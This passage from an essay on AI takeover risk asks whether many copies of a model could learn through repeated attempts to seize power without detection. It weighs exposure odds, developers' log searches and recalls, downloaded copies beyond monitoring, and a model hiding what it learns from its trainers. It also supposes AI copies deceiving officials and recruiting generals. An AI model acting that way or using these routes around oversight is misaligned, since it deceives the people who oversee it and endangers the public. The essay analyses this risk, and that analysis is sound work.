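This works only if a failure doesn't lead people to the other copies. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of exposing what the model is doing, which would lead its developer to withdraw every copy. After 100 failures, the chance that the model is still running is about 37%. After 780, it is about 0.04%, the same as for the person who ran a 1% risk of ruin each time.

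If one copy of an AI model failed, it would probably expose all the others. A developer can search its stored conversations for other cases of the same behaviour, as OpenAI did when a few posts led it to a whole campaign. A ruler who survives a coup attempt by one colonel may suspect the others but still needs officers to run the army, whereas a company can replace every copy of a model with an older version within hours. Governments that caught one copy deceiving a minister would probably also distrust copies that had done nothing wrong.

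But many failed experiments would look like ordinary mistakes. If a copy gave a misleading figure in a negotiation, its user might just correct it. Developers earn money from their models, so they might fix one fault and keep the model running. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The Chinese operators whose reports OpenAI read were already running models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, where the developers couldn't monitor how the models were used.

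Downloaded copies would lose much of the benefit of pooling experience, though, unless someone collected it and used it for training. An AI that wanted to learn in secret would have to organise this without its developer's help, or hide what it was learning from the people who trained it. Neither seems impossible, but either would make discovery more likely.

Pooled experience would help least with attempts to seize power, since nobody would give an AI that job as ordinary work. A model might have practised millions of negotiations and never have asked a general to betray a president. Its copies could approach many generals at once, but if one general reported the approach, the others would probably hear about it before they had answered.
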